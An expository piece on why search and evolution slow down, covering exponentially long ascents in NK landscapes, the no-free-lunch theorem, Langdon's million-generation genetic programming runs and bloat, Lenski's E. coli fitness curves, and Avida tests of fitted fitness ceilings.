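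### When even a local optimum is out of reach

In the examples so far, the search slowed down as it approached a local optimum. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, describe a less familiar failure, in which a search takes exponentially long to reach any local optimum, even if there is only one.

A three-bit example shows how a climb can be much longer than the distance to the peak. Suppose the strings 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100 have fitnesses 1 to 8 in that order. A search that always accepts the smallest available improvement visits all eight, although flipping the first bit of 000 would have reached the peak in one step. Bits switch on and off repeatedly along the way because their best values depend on the other bits. With 100 bits, a similar route takes about 1.3 × 10^30 steps. A greedy search,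 which always takes the largest improvement, avoids the detour in this example, but on some landscapes every sequence of improving flips takes a long detour.

The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev worked out the consequences for biology in "Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution" (*Genetics*, 2019). He had proved several of the underlying theorems in a 2013 preprint, "Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes". These theorems concern NK landscapes whose tables may contain any numbers, chosen to make the search as hard as possible.

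- For K = 2 or more, there are landscapes and starting strings from which every series of improving single flips takes at least 2^(cN) steps to reach a local optimum, where c is a positive constant. This holds however the search chooses among the improving flips.
- No efficient method of any kind can find a local optimum on every landscape with K = 2, provided that a widely believed but unproven conjecture of complexity theory is true. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of N. The result also covers populations, crossover and neutral drift.
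- Some landscapes have a single peak, and from every string a route of at most N improving flips leads to it. A search that picks improving flips at random will still almost certainly need at least e^(cN^(1/3)) steps, again with a positive constant c. This is more than any fixed power of N when N is large.

K = 2 is the lowest value for which the first two results can hold, because efficient methods find even the global optimum when K is 0 or 1.

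If fitness can't exceed 1 and the climb takes 2^(cN) steps, the average gain per step is at most 2^(−cN). The fitness curve could therefore look nearly flat even though an improving flip is always available. The Royal Road also has plateaus without local optima, but those occur because the search has to wait for an improvement. Here the search keeps finding improvements, most of them tiny. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, Kaznatcheev argues that this can make selection weaken slowly, as a power law, which is consistent with the diminishing returns in long-running experiments on bacteria.

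The theorems show that such landscapes exist, but it is unclear how common they are. Tables filled at random give short walks in Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations. Biologists also have little direct evidence. In the survey that Kaznatcheev cites, the largest fully measured landscape covered only six sites in the genome. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long a population needs to find a sequence with a new function. They also found that this time grows exponentially with sequence length on many landscapes, including some where selection favours changes towards the target over a broad region.

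### The no-free-lunch theorem

On a fully random landscape, climbing and jumping show the same doubling because the strings already tried give no information about the rest. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a general version of this point, the no-free-lunch theorem.

Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function f that assigns a score in Y to each candidate in X. A search algorithm evaluates m different candidates, choosing each one on the basis of the scores it has already seen. Let d be a particular sequence of m scores. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any d,

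Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible functions f. So if every function is equally likely, all algorithms have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. They also have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on those scores.

There are eight possible functions that give each of three candidates a score of 0 or 1. Whichever candidate an algorithm tries first scores 1 in four of them. Whichever it tries second scores 1 in two of the other four. Every algorithm therefore finds a 1 within two evaluations in exactly six of the eight functions.

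No optimiser can therefore be the best on average over all possible problems. If one beats random search on some problems, it must do worse on others by enough to cancel the advantage. This is also true of an optimiser that rewrites itself, because the original program and all its revisions together still form one rule for choosing the next candidate from past scores. The theorem applies only to evaluations of new candidates, so an algorithm that wastes evaluations on copies of old ones, as the (1+1) EA does, can be worse than random search even on average.

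But almost all the functions in this average have no pattern. Describing one for 100-bit strings generally means listing about 1.3 × 10^30 scores, whereas an NK landscape with 100 bits and K = 2 needs only 800 contributions and a list of which bits interact. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley later proved that the theorem holds for a smaller, equally weighted set of functions only if shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. Sets of structured problems rarely meet this condition. If we shuffle the scores of OneMax, for instance, one flip no longer changes fitness by exactly one point. So the theorem doesn't rule out an optimiser that does well across the structured problems people want to solve.

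### Learning which variables interact

An optimiser has to exploit a landscape's structure to do better than blind search. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations at K = 2, the highest local optima lie close together and more starting points lead to them than to lower optima, so finding a good solution helps locate better ones. On the Royal Road, the idealised genetic algorithm was fast because it had a list of blocks showing which bits belonged together.

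The landscapes that Kaznatcheev and Volgering constructed show how valuable such knowledge can be. Each is a chain of eight-bit groups in which each bit interacts only with bits in its own group or an adjacent one. From one particular starting string, every climb made of single-bit improvements is exponentially long. But an algorithm that uses the pattern of interactions can find the global optimum efficiently by working along the chain. For each setting of the few bits that link the finished part to the rest, it keeps only the best setting of the finished part. For a simpler chain of 100 bits, in which each depends only on the next, this takes about 400 small comparisons.

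A genetic algorithm receives only scores, so it would have to infer the interactions from them. In the three-bit example, flipping bit 1 of 000 lowers fitness by 0.17 and flipping bit 2 lowers it by 0.20. Without interactions, flipping both would lower fitness by 0.37, but the actual drop is only 0.03. Four evaluations are enough to show that the two bits interact.

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms look for such dependencies by fitting a probability model to the better candidates in a population. They then draw the next population from the model instead of using crossover and mutation. The simplest versions record only how often each bit is 1. Suppose half the selected strings are 000 and half are 111. Each bit is 1 half the time, so the simple model produces all eight strings equally often, including the six bad ones. A model that also records how pairs of bits vary together produces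 only 000 and 111. More elaborate versions use the data to choose which few variables each variable depends on, and represent these dependencies in a Bayesian network.

Learning the model also takes search effort. A 100-bit string has 4,950 pairs of bits and 161,700 groups of three, and a small population will show some correlations by chance. A fully random landscape has no structure to learn. Even when the interactions and all the tables are known, finding the global optimum of an NK landscape with K = 2 is in general NP-complete, according to work that Kaznatcheev cites, so nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. The chain is easy because its interactions are local, so the algorithm can solve it one part at a time.

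## Genetic programming run for up to a million generations

A bit string has a fixed length, so a search on OneMax or an NK landscape eventually runs out of improvements. Genetic programming evolves programs, which can grow, so it might keep finding improvements for longer. William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, has tested this since 2017 by running such searches far longer than usual. He took the idea from Richard Lenski's decades-long experiment with evolving bacteria.

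### A task with a perfect score

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) began with a standard exercise, the six-input multiplexer. Two of the six input bits form an address from 0 to 3, and the program must output whichever of the other four bits the address points to. A program's fitness is the number of the 64 possible inputs it gets right.

Each program was a tree. Each leaf was one of the six inputs, and every other node was a logical function: AND, OR, NAND (the opposite of AND) or NOR (the opposite of OR). The node at the top, called the root, gave the program's output. Each population had 500 programs. To choose a parent, the algorithm drew seven programs at random and took the fittest. Every child came from crossover at randomly chosen branches, without mutation.

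The populations usually solved the task early, though one got stuck at a score of 62. In a typical run, all 500 programs had the maximum fitness of 64 for the first time in generation 312. The best fitness could not rise after that, so the long flat stretch that followed is not evidence that genetic programming runs out of improvements.

The programs themselves kept changing, but mostly in places that didn't affect their output. One program from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which only 111 affected its output. Over the 500 generations after generation 312, 99.6% of children differed from their main parent only in branches that had no effect in that parent. Those branches had no effect because they lay below a function whose output was the same for all 64 inputs.

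Even these swaps could reduce fitness, because a new branch sometimes stopped the function above it from being constant. This happened to about two of the 500 children in each generation. Only about two children per generation had changes anywhere else, and about 40% of those lost fitness.

### A task with room for small gains

The multiplexer allows only 65 different scores. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) switched to a task where a score can improve by tiny amounts. The programs had to reproduce the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points between −1 and 1, using x, 250 constants and the four arithmetic operations. Fitness depended on the average error. They also counted the points at which a program came within 0.01 of the target, but did not use this count for selection.

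| Population | Runs | Generations reached | Improvements per run | Runs within 0.01 at all 48 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 389 to 3,583 | 9 |
| 500 | 6 | 23,937 to 111,582 | 664 to 5,852 | 3 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,251 to 1,000,000 | 3 to 2,921 | 0 |

With 4,000 programs, seven of the ten runs made more than a thousand improvements, in ever smaller steps. The number of improvements was a poor guide to a run's final accuracy. One run ended with an average error of 0.00064 after 389 improvements, and another with 0.00073 after 1,871. The most accurate run reached an error of about a billionth, which is close to the limit of the 32-bit numbers it used. All ten runs ended because a program hit the size limit of 15 million nodes.

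Langdon and Banzhaf then reduced the population so that each program could use more memory. The largest programs reached almost 400 million nodes. Only four runs, each with 48 programs, lasted a million generations. They made 3, 7, 8 and 11 improvements. One of them was an extreme case of premature convergence, in which the best program from generation 19 onwards ignored x and always returned about 0.077. A constant near the middle of the target values has a lower average error than many rough attempts at the curve, so programs that matched more of the points died out.

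Some small populations did keep improving. One made 2,921 improvements, the last in generation 752,071, in a program of 13 million nodes. That run ran out of memory fewer than 6,000 generations later, so the two most striking results, a million generations and thousands of improvements, come from different runs.

### Bloat

The target polynomial equals x · x · (x − 1) · (x − 1) · (x + 1) · (x + 1), which a program can express in a few dozen nodes. Researchers have known since genetic programming began that programs can grow far larger than their task requires, which they call bloat.

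A common explanation for program growth is that useless code makes crossover less likely to cut useful code. Suppose two programs contain the same 100 useful nodes, but one has 200 nodes in total and the other 20,000. A random cut falls in useful code half the time in the first program and once in 200 times in the second. Both have the same fitness, but more of the larger program's children work, so large programs gradually replace smaller ones. Langdon's multiplexer results fit this account. In a typical run, when two perfect parents had a child with lower fitness, the parent that supplied the child's root was smaller than average in 90% of cases.

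This pressure weakens as programs grow. If every program in a population has the same fitness, the algorithm in effect chooses parents at random, and the average program size is as likely to fall as to rise. Langdon estimated that this happens when program size reaches roughly the population size times the number of useful nodes, because only about one child per generation is then cut within its useful code. For 500 programs with 497 useful nodes each, that is about 250,000 nodes.

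He checked the idea with ten runs of 100,000 generations and only 50 programs each. The largest program in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end the average program size was at most 6% of that run's maximum. Only two of the ten runs solved the task.

On the polynomial task, bloat rarely stopped. In the first run with 4,000 programs, average size grew roughly as the number of generations to the power 1.2 and reached about 34,000 nodes by generation 1,000.

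### How a change gets lost

Langdon argues that code can also become insensitive to change simply because it lies deep in a program. His argument starts from entropy, a measure of information. For a node that outputs 1 on a fraction p of the 64 multiplexer inputs and 0 on the remaining fraction q, the 2017 paper defines entropy as

S = −64 (p log₂ p + q log₂ q).

Each input bit is 1 in half the cases, so its entropy is 64 bits, or one bit per case. The AND of two different input bits is 1 in a quarter of the cases, so its entropy is 64 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415), or 51.9 bits. Some information is lost because three combinations of inputs all give 0. The AND of all six input bits is 1 in only one case and has an entropy of 7.4 bits. The AND of a bit and its opposite is always 0, so its entropy is zero.

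A later function can raise the entropy again. For instance, the OR of two such ANDs on four different inputs has 63.3 bits. But no later function can recover a distinction that an earlier one has lost, because it receives only the outputs of the nodes directly below it.

The same loss hides changes to the program. Suppose crossover flips a node's output in all 64 cases, and the node feeds an AND whose other input is 1 in half of them. The AND's output then changes in only 32 cases. If each function further up the tree also halves the number of changed cases, it falls to 16, then 8. After ten such functions, the chance that any case still differs is at most one in 16. Once all 64 cases have their old values at some level, everything above that level gives the same output as before. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation.

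Arithmetic loses information too. *Dissipative Polynomials* (Langdon, Petke and Clark, 2021) gives the example of a sum of 100, which could have come from 99 + 1 or 98 + 2. Rounding also removes small differences. If a change of 0.1 is multiplied by 0.01 four times, a billionth is left. Adding this to 0.5 has no effect in 32-bit arithmetic, because the representable numbers near 0.5 are at least 30 billionths apart.

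Langdon and his co-authors also showed that this happens without evolution. They generated ten random expressions of 25,001 nodes from additions and multiplications, replaced one random branch in each, and compared the outputs for 1,001 values of x. Nine of the changes did not affect any output. The tenth, the closest to the root at a depth of 47 levels, slightly altered 26 of the 1,001 outputs. Adding test cases doesn't solve the problem. Langdon's *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* describes similar experiments with 1,501 test cases, in which deep changes still seldom affected fitness.

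### Ten million injected errors

*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measures how often changing a value inside an evolved program leaves its output unchanged, using integers to avoid rounding. Langdon evolved ten programs for 1,000 generations on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. For each node in each program, he replaced the node's value with a random number on every one of 20 test cases and ran the rest of the program. Of the 9.7 million outputs, 99.7% stayed the same.

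Some errors disappeared where the program multiplied by zero, and most of the others disappeared where a function returned a default value. The chance that an error survived fell about a hundredfold for every 14 to 23 levels it passed through. Adding 1 to a value had much the same effect as replacing it with a huge random number. In the smallest program, which was 33 levels deep, errors at 7.5% of the nodes changed at least one output, compared with only 0.03% in a program 485 levels deep.

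For arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, Langdon (2021) estimates that about 100 nested operations are enough, on average, to keep a change from affecting the test results. The evolved polynomial programs had roughly the shape of random trees, and a large random binary tree has only about 5,000 nodes within 100 levels of the root, whatever its total size. In a program of 15 million nodes, about one random cut in 3,000 falls among those 5,000. A population of 4,000 such programs would therefore produce only one or two children per generation that had a good chance of differing in fitness from their parents. Selection can't separate good changes from bad ones in the other children.

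On OneMax and NK landscapes, improvements become rarer because of the problem. In these genetic programming runs, the search itself adds to the slowdown by building programs that respond less and less to change. *Evolving Open Complexity* (Langdon, 2021) reports that, as a result, "evolutionary progress slows to a dawdle".

It is unclear how much of the slowdown on the polynomial task is due to the depth of the programs, because they were also approaching zero error and the remaining gains would have shrunk anyway. One way to separate the two effects would be to restart the search from equally accurate but much shallower programs and see whether improvements become more frequent.

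Langdon and Banzhaf later continued the polynomial runs with even larger programs, some with more than two billion instructions and a depth of 20,000 levels. Their 2022 paper, *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, reports that improvements continued but that the programs' depth limited them.

Langdon has since tried linear genetic programming, in which a program is a list of instructions instead of a tree. The instructions read and write a small set of memory cells called registers. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) reports using such programs to predict the Mackey–Glass series, a standard example of a chaotic sequence. The runs reached 100,000 generations and four million instructions, and they typically found hundreds of improvements in their later stages.

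Crossover and mutation again had little effect on most of the long, successful programs. But almost all of their instructions lost no entropy and only moved information between registers. So a program can become insensitive to change even if few of its instructions lose information, and the simple explanation for trees, that information is lost steadily at every level, does not apply here.

### What the computation bought

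Generations are a misleading measure of effort when population sizes differ so much. The first polynomial run with 4,000 programs evaluated about 25 million candidates in 6,370 generations and made 2,139 improvements, or one per 12,000 candidates. A run of a million generations with 48 programs evaluates 48 million candidates, almost twice as many. The best of the four runs that lasted that long made one improvement per four million candidates.

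Bloat also increases the computation needed to evaluate each candidate. If program size grows as the number of generations to the power 1.2, and the computer evaluates every node, total computation grows as the number of generations to the power 2.2. A run twice as long then takes about 4.6 times as much computation.

Faster software made up for part of this. *Continuous Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019), the conference version of the polynomial study, reports up to 149 billion operations per second on a single computer. By 2022 the speed was equivalent to 1.1 trillion operations per second.

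The later figure counts operations that the computer skipped. If a change's effect disappears before it reaches the root, the child must have the same fitness as its parent, so the computer can stop evaluating it. With this shortcut, running time grows almost in proportion to the number of generations. In the Fibonacci runs, the computer had to evaluate only 2.9% of the operations by generation 1,000. But the shortcut saves the most on children that turn out no different from their parents, so it speeds up the evaluation of useless changes without making useful ones more common.

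The value of the extra computation depends on how improvement is measured. Nine of the ten runs with 4,000 programs produced a program within 0.01 of the polynomial at every point, which is enough for someone who needs two decimal places. Reducing the average error from a hundredth to a billionth adds seven more correct decimal places, but only one of those runs reached a billionth.

### Many shallow programs

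If depth hides changes, one remedy is to keep most of the code close to the output. In *Evolving Open Complexity*, Langdon sketched but did not run a structure of 1,300 small programs, averaging about nine levels high, placed side by side with gaps between them. The gaps would carry data between the programs and their environment, which supplies the inputs and determines fitness. A change anywhere would have to pass through only a few functions before it had a measurable effect.

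In *Sustaining Evolution for Shallow Embodied Intelligence*, Langdon and Hulme (2024) made the same proposal for robots and other artificial systems that learn by acting in the world. They suggest a porous arrangement of many shallow trees, which they compare to mangroves. Software engineers already do something similar when they test small parts of a large system separately, partly because a fault deep inside it may not be visible from outside.

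An experiment by Langdon (2023) is the closest thing to a test so far. It used ensembles, which are groups of programs whose results pass through a branching network. The populations converged early, perhaps on inferior solutions, but later made thousands of small improvements. Changes deep inside individual programs again had no effect. With 32-bit numbers, programs between 10 and 100 levels deep were the easiest to improve, which supports the case for limiting depth.

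Some members of the ensembles still became bloated, so the experiment did not show what happens when a system stays shallow. The network that joined the programs also lost some information, even though it used more precise 64-bit numbers. When many small programs work together on one result, something must combine their outputs, and a long chain of combining steps could bring back the problem the shallow design was meant to solve.

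Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025) suggest another remedy in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, a theoretical study of how long a basic form of linear genetic programming takes to reach its goal. They conclude that the method can do better if programs stay as small as the task allows and each mutation changes several instructions at once.

A direct test of Langdon's proposal would compare the improvement curves of a shallow system and a single deep program given the same task and computing time. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

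## Bacteria and digital organisms: does a slowing curve have a ceiling?

The experiment that inspired Langdon's long runs began in 1988, when the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. The conditions have stayed the same, and the populations have improved more and more slowly. The record is long enough for biologists to fit a curve to the early data and check it against the later data.

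### Daily transfers and fitness contests

Each day, researchers move a random one per cent of every culture (0.1 ml) into 9.9 ml of fresh medium containing a little glucose. Each flask starts the day with about five million cells, which multiply about a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, according to *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (Baake, González Casanova and colleagues, 2018). A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so each population goes through roughly 2,400 generations a year. The experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic forced a freeze, according to *The stagnation paradox* (2021).

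Unlike a genetic algorithm, the experiment has no step that scores the candidates. Cells that leave more descendants by the evening make up more of the next morning's sample. Researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. The bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can measure the fitness of any stored generation by having it compete against the ancestor.

The researchers mix the two types in equal amounts and let them grow together for a day. A harmless genetic marker makes one type form red colonies on a test plate and the other white, so counting colonies before and after shows how much each has grown. Relative fitness is

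w = ln(growth factor of the evolved type) / ln(growth factor of the ancestor).

If the evolved bacteria multiply 179-fold while the ancestor multiplies 21-fold, w is 5.19/3.04, or about 1.7. This measures fitness when the two compete for the same glucose. *The stagnation paradox* points out that a strain with higher fitness need not grow faster than its ancestor when each is grown in its own flask. Grown separately, the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor.

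### Two curves and a forecast

During about the first 2,000 generations, beneficial mutations had such large effects that fitness rose in visible steps, as *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes. Progress then slowed considerably. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (Good and Desai, 2014) reports that biologists long took this as a sign that the bacteria were approaching a plateau.

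Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski challenged this view in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013). They fitted the bounded hyperbola and the power law to 50,000 generations of data. The best-fitting hyperbola, reported in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015), was w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431), which has a ceiling of 1.70. The best-fitting power law, with constants rounded as in Baake and colleagues, was w = (1 + 0.0051t)^(1/10.4), which has no ceiling.

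| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 500,000 (extrapolated) | 1.69 | 2.13 |

Half a million generations would take about two centuries. Even millions of generations ahead, the power law implies growth rates that some species of bacteria can already reach under ideal conditions, so Lenski and colleagues don't consider its predictions physically absurd.

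Both curves fit the populations' average fitness closely, with correlations of 0.969 for the hyperbola and 0.986 for the power law. The difference was clearer when Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted the curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations. The power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement. A graph on the experiment's website, The LTEE, compares both forecasts with the data.

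Lenski and colleagues then tested the curves on generations 40,000 to 60,000. Because the expected gains were so small, they ran 1,134 competitions, using samples from nine populations. The samples competed against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the ancestor, because closely matched opponents can compete for three days instead of one, which makes small differences easier to measure. Average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%.

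So even the power law slightly underestimated fitness, though the difference was only marginally significant. Fitness rose by 2.4% in the first half of the period and 2.7% in the second. The power law predicted a smaller gain in the second half, but the predicted drop was too small to detect reliably, so these figures aren't evidence that the slowdown had ended.

The hyperbola's ceiling of 1.70 looks too low, because the bacteria seem to have passed it within 10,000 generations of the last data used to estimate it. The two curves give a fitness of 1.63 and 1.66 at generation 40,000, and a further 5.1% brings it to 1.71 or 1.74 at generation 60,000. The margin is narrow, though, and the nine populations are not quite the same group as the twelve used to fit the original curves.

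Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the first 50,000 generations and found a smaller difference in fit between the hyperbola and the power law. They compared the curves with the measurements for each population instead of the average across populations, and the hyperbola explained 68.2% of the variation and the power law 70.1%. The power law also fit better when they measured fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. However, they constructed a hypothetical case in which fitness per cycle levels off while fitness per generation keeps rising, so the choice of measure could matter in principle.

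Their power law has a slightly different form, in which fitness after t generations is 1 + (0.000007t)^0.3. This gives 1.37 at 5,000 generations and 1.73 at 50,000, close to the original curve, but about 2.5 at 500,000 instead of 2.13. A curve without a ceiling fits the data better than one with a ceiling, but there is considerable doubt about how fast it will rise.

### Why the bacteria slow down

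A beneficial mutation usually helps less in an organism that is already fit, a pattern biologists call diminishing-returns epistasis. *Speed of evolution in large asexual populations with diminishing returns* (Fumagalli, Osella and colleagues, 2012) describes two studies that tested this by constructing every combination of a few beneficial mutations. Together, the mutations helped less than the sum of their separate effects.

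Baake and colleagues show how this can produce the power law. In their model, a mutation that adds 0.11 to the ancestor's fitness adds 0.11/w^4.2 in a population with fitness w. At a fitness of 1.70, it adds 0.012, about a ninth as much.

A smaller benefit also makes a mutation more likely to disappear by chance. Every mutation begins in a single cell, and each transfer leaves 99% of the cells behind. In the model, the chance that a mutation survives long enough to spread is proportional to its advantage over a day's growth, so the smaller benefit cuts this chance by another factor of nine.

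The experiment's design adds a further slowdown, which Baake and colleagues call the runtime effect. Fitter bacteria use up the glucose sooner. In the model, the ancestor takes about 4.2 hours to multiply a hundredfold, while a population with a fitness of 1.70 takes about 2.5 hours. A mutant with a given growth-rate advantage therefore has less time each day to increase its share of the population.

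The product of the three factors is 9.3 × 9.3 × 1.7, so fitness should rise about 150 times more slowly at generation 50,000 than at the start. In general, the rate of improvement is proportional to 1/w^9.4, and solving that equation gives a power law with exponent 1/10.4.

The runtime effect explains only a small part of this. Without diminishing returns, the rate would be proportional to 1/w and fitness would follow a square-root curve. If that curve passes through a fitness of 1.37 at generation 5,000, it reaches 3.1 at generation 50,000, far above the measured values. But Baake and colleagues obtained the figure of 4.2 by fitting the same fitness data, so the match shows only that diminishing returns could explain the slowdown.

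Competition between beneficial mutations, which biologists call clonal interference, also slows the bacteria's adaptation. The bacteria reproduce without sex, so two helpful mutations that arise in different cells can't combine as they might through crossover in a genetic algorithm. Instead, the two lineages compete until one displaces the other, and the loser's mutation is lost. The constants that Baake and colleagues estimated imply that a mutation strong enough to survive appears in the ancestral population roughly every 34 days and needs about 29 days to take over, so a second often appears before the first has finished spreading.

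Clonal interference slows evolution but doesn't by itself make it slow further over time. Fumagalli and colleagues note that in models where all beneficial mutations help equally, the logarithm of fitness still rises at a constant rate when lineages compete. Interference does limit the benefit of a larger supply of mutations. Lenski and colleagues tested nine populations, three of which had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal. Those three were fitter than the other six at every time point, but the standard deviation of fitness across all nine was only about 5%.

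The supply of beneficial mutations may also be running out, much as the supply of zeros does on OneMax. Good and Desai show that this would slow the bacteria's fitness gains even if no mutation affected the benefit of any other. They conclude that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between such explanations, so they also considered how many mutations the bacteria had accumulated.

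By generation 40,000, bacteria from populations with normal mutation rates carried about 60 mutations. Good and Desai estimate that fewer than 30 of these could be neutral, so most were probably beneficial. About half of the mutations appeared after generation 10,000, when fitness was rising much more slowly. Many existing explanations predict too few mutations at this stage.

The data are consistent with Good and Desai's two-epoch model. In the first epoch, the benefits of new mutations shrink rapidly. In the second, mutations keep accumulating and the range of their effects stays the same. If the model is right, the slowdown was temporary, and the logarithm of fitness should now rise at a roughly constant rate. The similar gains from generation 40,000 to 50,000 and from 50,000 to 60,000 would fit the model, but they are too uncertain to confirm it.

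### One population that may be stuck

One population, Ara+1, has nearly stopped improving, which the average curve doesn't show. Its fitness rose by 2.5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, but by only 0.2% in the second half of that period, which is too little to distinguish from zero. It was also the least fit of the nine populations, so it should have improved fastest if diminishing returns depended only on current fitness. Lenski and colleagues infer that Ara+1 has entered a part of the fitness landscape with fewer or smaller improvements nearby.

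They conjecture that the cause is Ara+1's unusual number of mutations from a mobile piece of DNA, which inserts itself into genes and often disables them. Disabling a gene can bring a quick gain, but it may leave less room for finer adjustments later. *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability* (2021) reports a pattern across the experiment that fits this idea. During the first 4,000 generations, bacteria with more insertions tended to be fitter. From generation 5,000 onwards, they tended to be less fit, while smaller changes to the DNA were still associated with higher fitness.

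### Measuring the mutations themselves

Biologists have also begun to measure the effects of many mutations directly instead of inferring them from the fitness curve. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (2023) reports the effects of disabling genes in the ancestor and in two lineages that evolved from it. These effects correlated with which genes later acquired mutations in the experiment. So the improvements available to a population at one time give some information about how it will evolve next.

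*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) tested five mutations typical of the first few thousand generations by inserting them into the ancestor, singly and in pairs. How much the mutations helped depended on how common the mutants were in the flask. A contest that starts with equal numbers may therefore misjudge how well a mutation does when it first appears in a single cell.

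The effects of individual mutations can vary irregularly even when their average changes smoothly. *Epistasis and evolution*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which 91 mostly harmful mutations became more harmful on average as yeast evolved for 10,000 generations in one environment. But some had a constant effect, others interacted with particular genes, and a few of the patterns ran in the opposite direction. In another environment, fewer of the mutations became more harmful. Langdon's programs, by contrast, became less sensitive to mutation as they evolved, so a slowdown doesn't imply that sensitivity to mutation is increasing or that it is decreasing.

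### A hundred continued runs in Avida

Testing a forecast takes decades with bacteria but much less time with digital organisms. Avida is a software platform in which the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors replace, add or delete instructions. Programs that perform useful tasks receive extra processor time, which lets them reproduce faster. An organism's fitness is its expected rate of reproduction.

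In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues (2018) used Avida to test whether a curve fitted to one part of a run could predict a limit on later fitness. They evolved ten populations from the same ancestor for 200,000 generations. The environment rewarded 77 logic tasks with one, two or three inputs, and an organism could earn each reward up to ten times. They then fitted a hyperbola and a power law to the base-2 logarithm of fitness, so each unit represents a doubling of fitness.

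The hyperbola fitted better in all ten populations. Wiser and colleagues compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion and found differences of 3,150 to 17,224, where a difference above 10 conventionally counts as very strong evidence. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the method treats the roughly 10,000 measurements in each run as independent, although fitness usually changes little from one to the next.

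They then took the most common program at the end of each run and used it to start ten new runs of 200,000 generations. If the hyperbolas gave the true ceilings, none of these 100 new runs should have passed them.

| Starting population | Predicted ceiling (doublings) | Highest fitness reached (doublings) | Runs above the ceiling, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 46.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 0 |
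| 3 | 53.2 | 59.0 | 3 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 75.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 2 |
| 7 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 47.2 | 56.2 | 4 |
| 9 | 48.5 | 73.0 | 6 |
| 10 | 48.0 | 45.2 | 0 |

Seventeen runs, from five of the ten starting populations, passed their predicted ceiling. The best run from population 9 passed it by 24.5 doublings, so its fitness was about 24 million times the predicted maximum. Populations 6 and 7 passed theirs by only about 3% on the logarithmic scale, which could reflect an ordinary error in estimating the ceiling.

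The abstract's claim that fitness "often far exceeds" the ceiling is stronger than these results support. Eighty-three runs stayed below it, and ten of the seventeen exceptions came from two starting populations. Wiser and colleagues reply that a ceiling is supposed to hold forever, so a single run above it refutes it, while a run that stays below it for another 200,000 generations proves little. This is a good argument against treating the fitted ceilings as absolute limits.

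The hyperbolas, which are bounded, usually forecast the next 200,000 generations better than the power laws did. For five starting populations, the continued runs consistently fell short of even the hyperbola, and the power law was further off because it always predicted more. For four others, the hyperbola described the ten runs better as a group, although individual runs varied widely. Only one starting population produced many runs that exceeded the power law's prediction as well as the hyperbola's.

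Wiser and colleagues also argue that most of the ceilings can't be real, because all the populations descend from one ancestor. Mutations could in principle lead from any population back to that ancestor and then to the fittest organism in another population, with every program along the way able to reproduce. But fitness would have to halve dozens of times on the way back, and selection would almost certainly eliminate the lineage long before it reached the ancestor. The argument shows that higher fitness is possible, but not that a population has a practical chance of reaching it.

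If the set of possible programs is finite and the environment doesn't change, some program must have the highest fitness. Wiser and colleagues accept this but note that this maximum may be too far away to affect any run people can carry out.

### How rare jumps mislead a fitted curve

In Avida, performing a new task can immediately double an organism's fitness. If the program performs the task ten times in a loop, fitness can rise by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand. Such jumps are rare, and between them fitness rises only slightly as programs evolve to copy themselves more efficiently.

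The starting population with the most extreme result had improved little between generations 80,000 and 200,000, so most of the measurements lay on an almost flat stretch of the curve. A hyperbola fitted to such data tends to have a ceiling just above the flat stretch, because the data don't yet include the next jump. Soon after the second phase began, one run rose from just under 40 doublings to more than 60 in a few quick steps. Several other runs from the same population rose more slowly but later overtook it. If the first jumps had come slightly earlier, they would have been part of the original run and raised the predicted ceiling.

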